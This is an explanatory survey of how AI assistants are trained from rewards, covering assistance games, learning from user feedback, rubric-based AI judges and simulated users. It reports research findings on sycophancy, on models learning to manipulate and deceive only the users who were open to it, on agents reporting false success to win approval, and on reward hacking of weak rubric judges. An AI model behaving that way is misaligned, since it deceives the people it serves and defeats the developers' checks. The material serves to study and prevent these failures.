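Ten people then took the principal's place in a version with lemons and plums. They scored 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 alone, while artificial principals scored 4.6 with it. The assistant collected the wrong fruit in 12% of the games with people, and the gap between people and artificial principals disappeared when those games were excluded. The assistant had learned to interpret the habits of its training partner, which differed a little from people's.

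These games had only a handful of possible goals. With more, planning for every set of beliefs the agent might come to hold quickly takes too much computation. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives exact solutions for cases where the agent can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version in which the two players meet repeatedly. Its algorithms run efficiently and guarantee, over many rounds, about 63% (1 − 1/*e*) of the reward that the best pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same. This is a worst-case limit, so it doesn't rule out much better results on ordinary tasks.

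In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about placing blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct action earns +1 and each incorrect one −1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lowered its reward.

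AssistanceZero separates inferring the person's goal from choosing actions. One network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from a program that plays Go and chess uses those predictions to plan. The assistant practised with a simulated player that combined planning with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 building sessions.

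With the simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of each house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that learned by imitation, including imitation of an expert helper, reduced them only to 241. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the player broke one extra block, it would remove the other extra blocks.

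The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which made learning easier. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain reward by stopping the player from building. With a shared reward, the assistant gets the same reward whoever places a block.

But the assistance game still needed a reward function. The training program scored every block against the plan, which was hidden from the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that chat assistants could train in a similar way, using written task descriptions that only a simulated user and an AI judge can see. Someone would still have to write goals that resemble what people want, and the judge would have to detect when a conversation had met them.

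### Hiding details on purpose

Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, put this idea into practice. They started with long, detailed descriptions of photographs and used a language model to split each one into separate facts, such as the colour of a car. They hid between 1 and 15 of these facts and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for a picture. The assistant, a language model with 8 billion parameters, could question a simulated user who knew the full description but volunteered nothing. It then wrote the final description for an image generator. Its reward was

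number of hidden facts in the final description / number of hidden facts.

No question needs a separate score, because the gains from successive questions add up to the total, like the step-by-step rewards in the Playhouse.

Training raised the share of hidden facts the assistant recovered from 28% to 78% when it could ask one question per fact. When it could ask nothing, it recovered 15% before training and 14% after, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses. Training with simulated users who might lose patience gave no clear advantage, even when the test users were impatient. Trained assistants that could choose when to stop asking stopped too early, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than they did with a fixed number of questions.

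The researchers then tested the assistant with 76 people in 456 rounds. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching picture, and answered the assistant's questions until they chose to stop or had answered 15.

| Average per round | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words exchanged in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
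| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got better pictures in less time, though they read and wrote more. The similarity figures come from a model that converts images into lists of numbers and compares them on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The gain nearly doubled, but from a very small base, and the study didn't establish that participants would have noticed the difference or cared about it. Participants also had the photograph in front of them throughout, whereas a person who asks for "something for the living-room wall" may not know the answers to an assistant's questions until it asks them.

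Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that people with different goals may have reason to mislead an assistant that serves them all. If a household robot sets the heating to the average of what two people ask for, the one who wants 20 degrees may ask for 24 to pull the result up. The paper explores whether making people act on their stated preferences, at some sacrifice to themselves, would discourage such exaggeration.

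### "No, I meant the other file"

Developers can also learn from past conversations. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, analysed WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. About 27% of users' messages were second attempts that told the model something about what had gone wrong, while only about 1% were praise.

Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction turns a user's complaint into a preference between two responses. Suppose an assistant summarises the wrong file and the user replies "no, I meant the other file". The model rewrites its original summary using this reply. Training then makes the rewrite more likely than the original, given the conversation *before* the complaint and a short profile of the user drawn from earlier conversations. This uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as training on comparisons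 by paid raters, but doesn't need the raters.

This works well if the model had enough information to choose correctly. If nothing in the conversation or the profile indicated which file the user meant, the model should have asked, but the pair teaches it to make a different guess.

Training raised the model's win rate against ChatGPT's original answers from 32.5% to 52.0%, as scored by an AI judge. A model trained on fresh answers written without seeing the users' complaints reached 46.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on what users had said. In a small study, ten people preferred the trained model's answers over the starting model's 73% of the time. In another experiment, simulated users pointed out the faulty step in a mathematical solution without correcting it. Training on these exchanges raised average accuracy on four sets of reasoning problems from 26.5% to 31.8%.

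The method used reward models to filter out poor requests and rewrites that were worse than the originals. Training raised scores on the user-based tests by 23.4 points with this filter and by 2.5 without it. Unfiltered complaints therefore helped little, and much of the benefit came from using reward models to choose which ones to train on.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used the same collection to train a reward model. A language model sorted users' replies into four levels: rejection (1), correction of an error (2), engagement with the answer (3) and explicit satisfaction (4). It set aside replies that gave no clear sign either way. "No, I meant the other file" would be a correction, so the original answer gets a 2. The reward model learns to predict the probability that a reply will be above each level, and its score is

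*R* = 1 + *P*(above 1) + *P*(above 2) + *P*(above 3).

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the score is 2.4. Unlike a comparison, this score is meaningful on its own, so developers can use it to compare answers to different questions.

The resulting reward model, trained without preference pairs from paid raters, did about as well as conventional ones on standard tests. It was among the weaker models on one popular benchmark but the best on another that checks whether a model ignores length and style. Using it to train a chat model raised the chat model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 using a conventional reward model.

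Some users complain when an assistant rightly refuses a dangerous request. The researchers found and fixed 572 such cases, about 0.3% of their 186,000 examples. When they left these cases unfixed, the reward model's accuracy at preferring a justified refusal fell from 90% to 29%. An assistant trained with that reward model could have learned to stop refusing dangerous requests.

### Thanks for a failed job

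*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied small language models that learned from reactions over weeks or months. Each day, an agent shopped for simulated users in an online store, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the judge saw the true outcome, the agent's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the agent judged its own work, its score rose at first and then fell, ending at 5 in the year-long runs.

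Kongsilp then used a separate model to interpret users' reactions. That model treats a reply like "no, I meant the other file" as a sign that the agent partly failed. The agent tries again, changing only what the user objected to. If the user approves, the second attempt becomes a training example, and the agent also learns to prefer it to the first.

Polite users caused the trouble. One shopper warmly thanked an agent for trying, although it had bought nothing, and the reading model gave the attempt full marks. Three of five agents trained on such readings collapsed on the first day and almost never bought anything again. A revised reading model first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1% of polite complaints and departures for success, compared with 16% before. Four of five agents trained with the revised model scored 53 to 60 after two weeks. But clear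 approval was rare, so they had only about two new examples a day, and by day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp does not settle what caused this decline.

In a customer-service test, even reading customers' reactions accurately was not enough. The customers couldn't see the company's database, so they often sincerely thanked an agent that had failed to change their booking. Failures made up 80% of the conversations chosen for training based on these reactions. After that training, the larger of two models completed 4% of its test tasks, down from 23%. Training only on true successes also lowered its overall score, to 13%, so the customers' mistakes don't account for the whole decline. The difference was larger on airline tasks, where the model completed 35% after training on true successes and 2% after training on reactions.

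All of these users were simulated, and the shopping agents mostly learned the narrow skill of completing a purchase. The customer-service result still depends on the ordinary fact that a traveller who is told a flight is cancelled usually believes it until at least the next card statement.

### Trained to please

The main objection to learning from users is that they can be satisfied even when the agent has served them badly. Suppose a customer's cancellation has failed. Perhaps 20% of customers will approve of the conversation if the agent admits this, and perhaps 90% if it reports success. An agent trained on approval learns to report success, even without intending to deceive. *Sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, can develop in the same way.

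In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The model had started to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. Before release, the update had done well in the usual automatic tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

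In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models on approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy and travel booking. The models learned to manipulate and deceive the users. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved well with everyone else. This would barely change average approval. If manipulation raised approval among that 2% from 50% to 100%, overall approval would rise by one percentage point, which a company might welcome as a small improvement.

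Users' approval is still useful evidence. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI noted, and ignoring users would leave developers relying on hired raters, who can also be fooled. These are good reasons to keep users' reactions as one signal among several, but they don't justify training an agent to maximise approval.

Assistance games offer a more basic remedy, since they reward the agent for meeting the goal rather than for appearing to meet it. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a programming assistant whose reward depends on tests that the user can't see, which gives it a reason to fix bugs that the user would never notice. But this protection applies only in training, where developers have a record of the goal that is hidden from the agent. After release, the agent has to infer the goal from what real users do and say, and developers have no such record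 to check it against.

Filters help with particular faults, as the 572 complaints about refusals show, but someone has to anticipate the fault. Williams and colleagues tried using another language model to remove manipulative conversations from the training data. This sometimes worked and sometimes led to subtler manipulation that the filter missed. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy before release, which is an obvious precaution. But these tests also depend on someone anticipating the fault, and in the experiments with simulated users, standard sycophancy tests often failed to detect the manipulation.

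Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only where the user could check the result. A user is the best judge of which file she meant, but may not know whether the tax advice in it is correct. Otherwise, Kongsilp suggests looking at what people do later, such as returning a purchase or making the same request again. An agent can't influence this evidence as easily by being charming, but the evidence arrives late, and for a lot of advice, such as whether to leave a job, it never arrives.

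## Written criteria and AI judges as the reward

Since 2025, many developers have trained language models by describing good behaviour in words and having another model check each response against the description. The description is usually a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to education, where they help different markers apply the same standard. A rubric states what earns credit in words anyone can read, unlike a user's thanks or a rater's choice between two answers. It doesn't have to define "polite" or "near" as precisely as code would, because the model applying it can interpret ordinary language.

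### From a request to a reward

Suppose a tenant tells an assistant that the boiler stopped working on Monday and asks for a letter to the landlord. The assistant writes two versions. Letter A reads well but mentions a promise from the landlord that the assistant invented. Letter B is accurate but long and timid. An *AI judge* receives the request, a letter and the rubric, and decides whether each criterion is true of the letter.

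| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the boiler stopped working on Monday | 4 | yes | yes |
| Asks for a repair by a definite date | 3 | yes | yes |
| Is firm but polite | 2 | yes | no |
| Is under 150 words | 1 | yes | no |
| Claims something the tenant never said | −2 | yes | no |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn such verdicts into a single reward with the formula

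*R* = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features avoided) / (sum of all weights),

ignoring the minus signs. The letters then score

A: (4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0)/12 ≈ 0.83
B: (4 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.75.

Letter A wins despite the invented promise. If the penalty for inventions has a weight of 5 instead of 2, A scores 10/15 ≈ 0.67 and B scores 12/15 = 0.80, so B wins.

A developer can also make some criteria essential. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of zero to any answer that fails an essential criterion, or that only partly meets two or more of them. If accuracy is essential, Letter A scores 0 and Letter B keeps its 0.75, so good style can't make up for a false statement.

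But strict requirements can leave an agent with little to learn from. These methods usually generate several answers to the same request and make the agent more likely to produce those that score above the group's average. If all eight letters in a group contain an invention, they all score zero, and training can't favour a letter with one small invention over one with six.

### Fixed rubrics, tailored rubrics and comparisons

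The landlord rubric suits only one request. Developers can also use more general instructions, or more specific ones.

| What guides the judge | Example for the landlord letter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | "How good is this letter, from 0 to 100?" | Nobody can tell which qualities the score rewards |
| A fixed rubric for all requests | Is it clear, accurate and polite? | It may miss what this tenant needs |
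| A rubric for each request | Does it mention Monday and ask for a repair date? | The writer has to foresee what a good letter contains |
| A rubric for each pair of answers | Which letter keeps closer to the tenant's facts? | Every comparison needs new criteria, which takes more computation |

In 2025, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues introduced Rubrics as Rewards, a prominent method that tailors the rubric to each request, and applied it to medical and scientific questions. The judge, often a larger model than the one being trained, reads the question, answer and rubric, then gives a score between 0 and 1.

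*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) used this kind of scoring, with a fixed rubric, to train a small language model to write short fiction. The reward climbed steadily towards its maximum, but the stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the trained model beat the original in 57.5% of comparisons. The paper's own method compares stories in pairs, on one criterion at a time. It adds a criterion every 100 steps and gives the newest one half the total weight, so the reward changes before the model can exploit it for long. This raised the win rate to 73.9%, and people preferred the new model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time.

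Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, write new criteria for every pair of answers. The judge notes how the two answers differ and then writes weighted criteria about those differences. General instructions, which the researchers call a meta-rubric, tell it how to do this. It scores each criterion from −2 to 2, according to which answer is better and by how much. Suppose it compares Letter B with Letter A and gives B +2 for accuracy (weight 5), −1 for tone (weight 3) and −1 for length (weight 1). The result is

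(5 × 2 − 3 × 1 − 1 × 1)/9 ≈ 0.67

in favour of B. Programs can add or subtract points for requirements such as a word limit. To save computation, the system compares each answer in a group with one randomly chosen member, so eight answers need 7 comparisons instead of 28.

On four tests of whether a judge picks the better of two answers, the Open Rubric System averaged 89.4%, compared with 84.3% for the best conventional reward model. The system's judge was a much larger model, but its advantage was similar when both used the same 8-billion-parameter model (82.6% to 77.6%). The conventional reward model had learned from 26 million preference pairs, while the system's judge had no special training. On one of the tests, accuracy was 90.7% when the criteria were based on the differences between the two answers and 86.2% when they were based on the request alone.

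The benefit for training is less certain. Replacing a conventional reward model with the Open Rubric System raised a chat model's average score on five benchmarks from 68.4 to 71.3. But about 2.1 of those 2.9 points came from a single benchmark, and the score on another fell slightly.

### Code for the word count, a judge for the tone

A program can count the words in the landlord letter more reliably than a judge can. Yu and colleagues apply this principle to questions about images, such as charts and geometry problems. If a criterion concerns a definite value, like the time on a clock, a language model extracts that value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model doesn't see the correct value, because it might copy that instead of the value in the response. It doesn't see the image either, because it might work out the answer itself and credit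 a response that never gave one. A judge scores the criteria that need interpretation, also without seeing the image.

The starting model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks. Training on checks of the final answer raised this to between 76.4 and 77.4, depending on the training questions. Training with rubrics raised it to between 77.7 and 78.2, which is 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with answer checks. For both methods, the researchers reported the saved version of the model with the best benchmark average, so these scores are probably slightly too high.

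They also tested the scoring system on 1,000 deliberately bad responses. It gave undeserved credit 18.0% of the time on the responses they had designed to fool it. The rate was 21.2% without the program and 22.4% when the language model could see the correct values. Every version was about 95% accurate on ordinary responses, so testing only those would have missed the difference. The difference matters because training would reinforce any response that fools the judge.

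Code can do even more of the checking when an agent acts through software tools. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) used a rubric for each task to train agents to use such tools safely. The criteria cover which tools the agent calls, what it enters into them, whether its reply is safe, and whether it helps. Code checks every kind of criterion except whether the agent refused the request, which a model judges.

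Training with the rubrics lowered the average risk score of an agent with 8 billion parameters from 52.7% to 15.9% on four safety tests. A simpler rule, which mainly rewarded refusing harmful requests and using tools for harmless ones, lowered it to 24.2%. The rubrics also reduced accuracy on ordinary tool calls from 83.7% to 79.5%. With a larger agent, the risk score was only slightly lower with the rubrics (24.8%) than with the simpler rule (26.4%). The researchers had to add a penalty for leaving out the written reasoning, because an agent could otherwise omit it as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria.

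### Gemini as task setter and judge

DeepMind's *SIMA 2* uses programs, people and an AI judge at different stages. The agent is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google language model, that plays three-dimensional games by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The team measures its success in three ways:

- In research environments, including the Playhouse, programs read the simulator's own data to check, for example, whether the agent has lifted a cube.
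- Commercial games rarely make such data available, so programs look for text or colours on the screen and check the agent's key presses.
- When neither method works, five people watch each recording and judge it independently.

For some tasks, the text that signals success must stay on the screen for several seconds. Some tasks also limit what the agent may do after finishing, so an agent that opens the right menu by accident and immediately closes it will fail. These rules resemble the one that repaired the cup program by requiring the cup to stay still for two seconds.

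After learning by imitation, the agent trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that programs could check. Contractors explored games from random starting points and suggested tasks, and the team removed those that people couldn't finish in time. Other tasks were screenshot questions with known answers. The resulting agent succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as human players. The improvement was about the same whether programs or people judged success.

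By contrast, the Playhouse agent that trained on six scripted tasks did poorly when people judged it. *SIMA 2* suggests that programmed rewards can do much better with more varied tasks and a language model that already understands the instructions. But the new agent differed from SIMA 1 in many other ways, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the programmed rewards contributed.

The researchers used the AI judge to help the agent improve in a new game, ASKA, without more human demonstrations. In ASKA, players build a Viking village. One Gemini model proposes a task that the agent could probably manage in its current situation. The separate Gemini judge described earlier then scores the attempt against a fixed rubric, and a score of at least 50 out of 100 counts as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

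The team first tested the judge separately from the task setter by using a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. The agent initially scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it did so on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of recordings by experienced players. However, the claim that it surpassed these players is weak, because the scores came from the same Gemini-based judge that had guided the training, and the agent may partly have learned to produce recordings that this judge overrates. The researchers had fitted the rubric to some human preferences, but they do not report how often the final scores agreed with human judgements.

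Better evidence comes from a test in which the game itself limited what the agent could achieve. The agent had trained on tasks from the Gemini setter, which concentrated on skills it lacked. Following a person's instructions, it got much further through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour.

The team also trained the agent in city scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. The agent's scores rose on nearly all of the city tasks and on most test tasks in natural landscapes, though the Gemini judge again did the scoring. Genie 3 generates its worlds as images, so a program has no list of objects and positions to check, and judging from video is the obvious alternative.

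These results support the idea that judging a task is easier than doing it. Without training on games, Gemini Pro completed only 7.0% of the tasks in the agent's training environments, and Flash-Lite completed 3.2%. Yet a Gemini model recognised success in ASKA well enough to help another agent improve.

### When the judge gives undeserved credit

A rubric reward can fail because the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. To separate these faults, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, using a rubric for each question. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference between the training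 judge's scores and the panel's had to come from the judging.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had just started to receive credit and calculated what share of their total weight came from criteria that all three panel members rejected. They called this share the *exploitation rate*. For example, if the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20 and all three members reject criteria with a weight of 13, the rate is 65%.

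| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Even a judge that made mistakes at random would wrongly credit some new criteria at each check. The rise in these errors under the weak judge is therefore better evidence of reward hacking than their level. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise, so using a more capable agent did not avoid the problem.

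Before training, the two judges had seemed much closer. On medical answers, the weak judge gave undeserved credit in 10.3% of its verdicts and the strong judge in 4.8%. A developer comparing only those figures might reasonably have chosen the weak judge to save money.

The researchers classified 53,447 cases of undeserved credit. In 36% of them, the judge gave credit for a multi-part criterion when the answer met only part of it. In another 35%, it credited something the answer had only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related but different point. For example, a judge might accept "please repair the boiler soon" as a request for a repair by a definite date. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many. Splitting multi-part criteria into separate ones would presumably prevent some of these mistakes.

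The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a separate test that scores medical conversations against criteria written by physicians. With the weak judge, the model's score rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.32 and stayed close to that.

A panel of leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a diagnostic that needs no judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write an answer, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answer without the rubric. The *self-internalization gap* is the average, over all the tokens in such answers, of

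ln *P*(token without the rubric) − ln *P*(token with the rubric).

If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is about −0.22. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to answer as if it could see the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, although the reward kept rising. In every main run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But it can't be used to detect a poor rubric, because it only measures how closely the model's behaviour matches what the model would do if it saw the rubric.

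### Higher scores and worse answers

With the strong judge, the panel found that the model deserved most of the credit it gained in training on medical questions. Panel members preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 86% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they judged overall quality without them.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
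|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Factual correctness | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Conciseness | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Relevance | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Safety | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Overall | 4.9 | 3.9 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. About 90% of the total weight went to criteria such as mentioning a fact or advising the user to see a doctor, and less than 9% to avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and made more claims, including more false ones. Rubric writers can list the ten facts that a good answer should mention, but not everything false or irrelevant that an answer might add.

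A better judge reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. On medical questions, the overall rating fell by about 1 point with the strong judge and 2.3 with the weak one. On scientific questions, it fell by 0.3 and 1.7 points, respectively. Bad judging therefore caused part of the decline, but the original model's answers still won more often in both subjects.

The judges without rubrics still had some written criteria. Their instructions named the qualities in the table and told them to rate a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. The experiment therefore compares detailed rubrics for each question with a short general rubric that directly penalises the trained model's habits. Some patients might prefer a longer answer. The increase in false claims is harder to excuse, although AI judges identified those too. The link between the rubrics' emphasis and the decline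 in quality is only a correlation, and the researchers describe their explanation as a plausible mechanism.

Criteria written by experts didn't fully solve the problem. HealthBench gives more weight to avoiding faults, about 22%. After training, the model trained with the strong judge scored higher on HealthBench, but its overall rating fell slightly, from 4.6 to 4.4, when the panel judged its answers without the physicians' criteria.

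### The specification problem in prose

Rubrics specify good behaviour in prose instead of code. This makes much of the problem easier, because a language model judging behaviour against a rubric can handle unforeseen requests, vague words and earlier messages much better than hand-written code can. But an agent trained on an imperfect rubric still learns to satisfy the rubric, even where it differs from the intended behaviour.

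Someone also has to choose the criteria, and that may take most of the effort. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the original model met about 25% of the medical criteria, by weight, when given only the question, and 75% when also given the rubric. Training with the weak judge raised the figure without the rubric to only 38%. The model could already write most of what the criteria required, but without the rubric it often failed to select the right things to include.

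Other models often write the criteria. Yu and colleagues used several leading models, and Loye and colleagues used GPT-5.1. An agent trained this way learns to meet the criteria those models write, and it isn't rewarded for qualities they habitually leave out.

Human judgements can improve the criteria. Jia and colleagues started with general instructions written by an expert, then had a model propose changes and kept the versions that made the judge's verdicts best match about 2,000 human choices between answers. On one test, this raised the judge's accuracy from 85.4% to 90.7%. The expert's instructions had evidently missed things that people considered when choosing, so human comparisons remain useful even when the final standard is in words.

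A written standard has a practical advantage: people can find and correct its faults. A developer who sees that answers are becoming longer and less accurate can add a criterion against false claims, or give more weight to an existing one. Correcting the same fault in a conventional reward model usually means collecting new comparisons and retraining it. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding penalties, changing the weights and updating rubrics during training, but leave testing these remedies to future work. Each remedy requires someone to read the agent's answers as well as its scores.

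## Simulated users in training and testing

A rubric or a reward model can only score a conversation that has taken place, so someone or something has to act as the user. Which agent scores higher can depend on how that user behaves. Suppose each customer of a shop has two recent orders and wants to return one of them. Agent A processes a return immediately. If the customer hasn't named the order, it guesses, and is right half the time. Agent B always asks which order to return, but 10% of customers give up before answering. Returning the right order earns a reward of 1.

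| Customers who name the order at the start | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 90% |
| 40% | 70% | 90% |

Both rows use the same reward function, but a different agent does better in each. In reinforcement learning, an environment's *transition function* is the rule for what happens after each action. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) points out that for a conversational agent, the user is the transition function. A reward therefore doesn't define an interactive task unless the user's behaviour is also specified.

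### Who plays the user

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes training agents through interaction with humans as ideal but impractical. Reinforcement learning needs far more episodes than people have time for, and people never behave exactly the same way twice, which makes tests hard to repeat.

The Playhouse team mostly used recordings instead. They rebuilt the room from a recorded episode and replayed the setter's movements and messages step by step while the new agent acted freely. The instructions came from real people and suited the room, but the replayed setter could not react to the agent.

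In the raters' example, the solver asks whether to put the white ball or the red one in the box. Suppose the recording comes from an episode in which the solver picked up the red ball without asking. When the new agent asks "The white or the red one?", it gets no answer, because the original solver never asked. The next message may be a request for something else. The reward model may still credit the agent for a relevant question, but the agent gets no practice in using the answer. If the original solver did ask, the answer "The red one" appears at the recorded moment whether or not the new agent has asked, and by then the agent may already have put the white ball in the box.

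A *learned setter* can respond to the solver. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trained one by behavioural cloning on human setters, froze it, and let solvers practise with it. In live interactions with people, these solvers did as well as those trained with replayed setters. They did significantly worse on the 162 challenging scenarios, but equally well on an easier set. The learned setter may have given too few difficult instructions, since an imitator mostly produces what is common in its data.

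Most developers now simulate users by prompting a language model to act as one. The prompt describes a goal that the agent cannot see, and the model writes the user's messages. This requires no recordings, and the model can answer almost any question. However, these models are trained to be helpful assistants, so they may behave very differently from most customers.

### People and simulators on the same 165 tasks

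Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how simulated users differ from real people. They used τ-bench, a popular test in which an agent handles requests from customers of an airline or an online shop. The agent can look up and change database records, and must follow company policy. Normally a language model plays the customer. They recruited 451 people to play the same customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

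They summarised the comparison in the *User-Sim Index*, which is the average of six scores out of 100. Four of the scores compare behaviour: communication style, how the user gives information, how the user handles uncertainty and clarification, and how the user reacts when things go wrong. Each combines several simple measurements, such as the percentage of messages with a polite word. If a measurement is *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, its score is

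100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. The fifth score is 100 minus the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

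The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing the three groups of participants with one another gave 92.7, which serves as a realistic ceiling.

| Score | Best simulator | People compared with other people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Giving information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to problems | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rates | 88.1 | 91.9 |
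| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **76.0** | **92.7** |

Stronger models were not reliably better simulators. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1, while the much more capable Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

The simulators were generally too polite, too talkative and too forthcoming. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. In one task, where a customer wants to return an air purifier, a participant answered the agent's request for a name and postcode with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and sent eight messages in total. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three messages.

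People also reacted to mistakes differently from simulated users. When the agent found the wrong flight booking, one participant typed "Wrong reservation" twice. In the same task, GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong booking.

These habits make the agent's work easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, according to the benchmark's automatic check. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most lenient. It succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained to behave like people or users than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role instructions, not to greater realism. One of the four models, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

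Telling the simulator to behave more like a person lowered the overall index from 70.9 to 64.6 in a test of GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. The prompt asked it to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%, but uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%. Only one prompt was tested, so a better one might work.

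The index also has weaknesses. It compares averages, so a simulator that is polite in 15% of its messages in every conversation would match a population in which a few people are always polite and most never are. It also detects emotions and complaints by matching words, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

### A score of 0 for a satisfied customer

The study's second finding is that the benchmark's own reward often differed from participants' judgements of success. At the end of each conversation, a program gives the agent 1 if the database matches the expected final state and 0 if it doesn't. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successes, and 33% of those that scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes. On these figures, they were no more likely to call a conversation a success if it scored 1. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness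 and overall performance were also almost the same for both scores.

The program and the participants may disagree for several reasons. The program may reject a good solution that its authors didn't expect. It also gives 1 when the agent correctly refuses a request that company policy forbids, while the customer may reasonably say that the task wasn't completed. Of the conversations that participants described as blocked by policy, 81% scored 1. Customers can also be wrong, as when Kongsilp's simulated customers thanked an agent that had failed to change their booking. The study doesn't establish how much each reason contributes, so we can't assume that the participants were right and the program was wrong whenever they disagreed.

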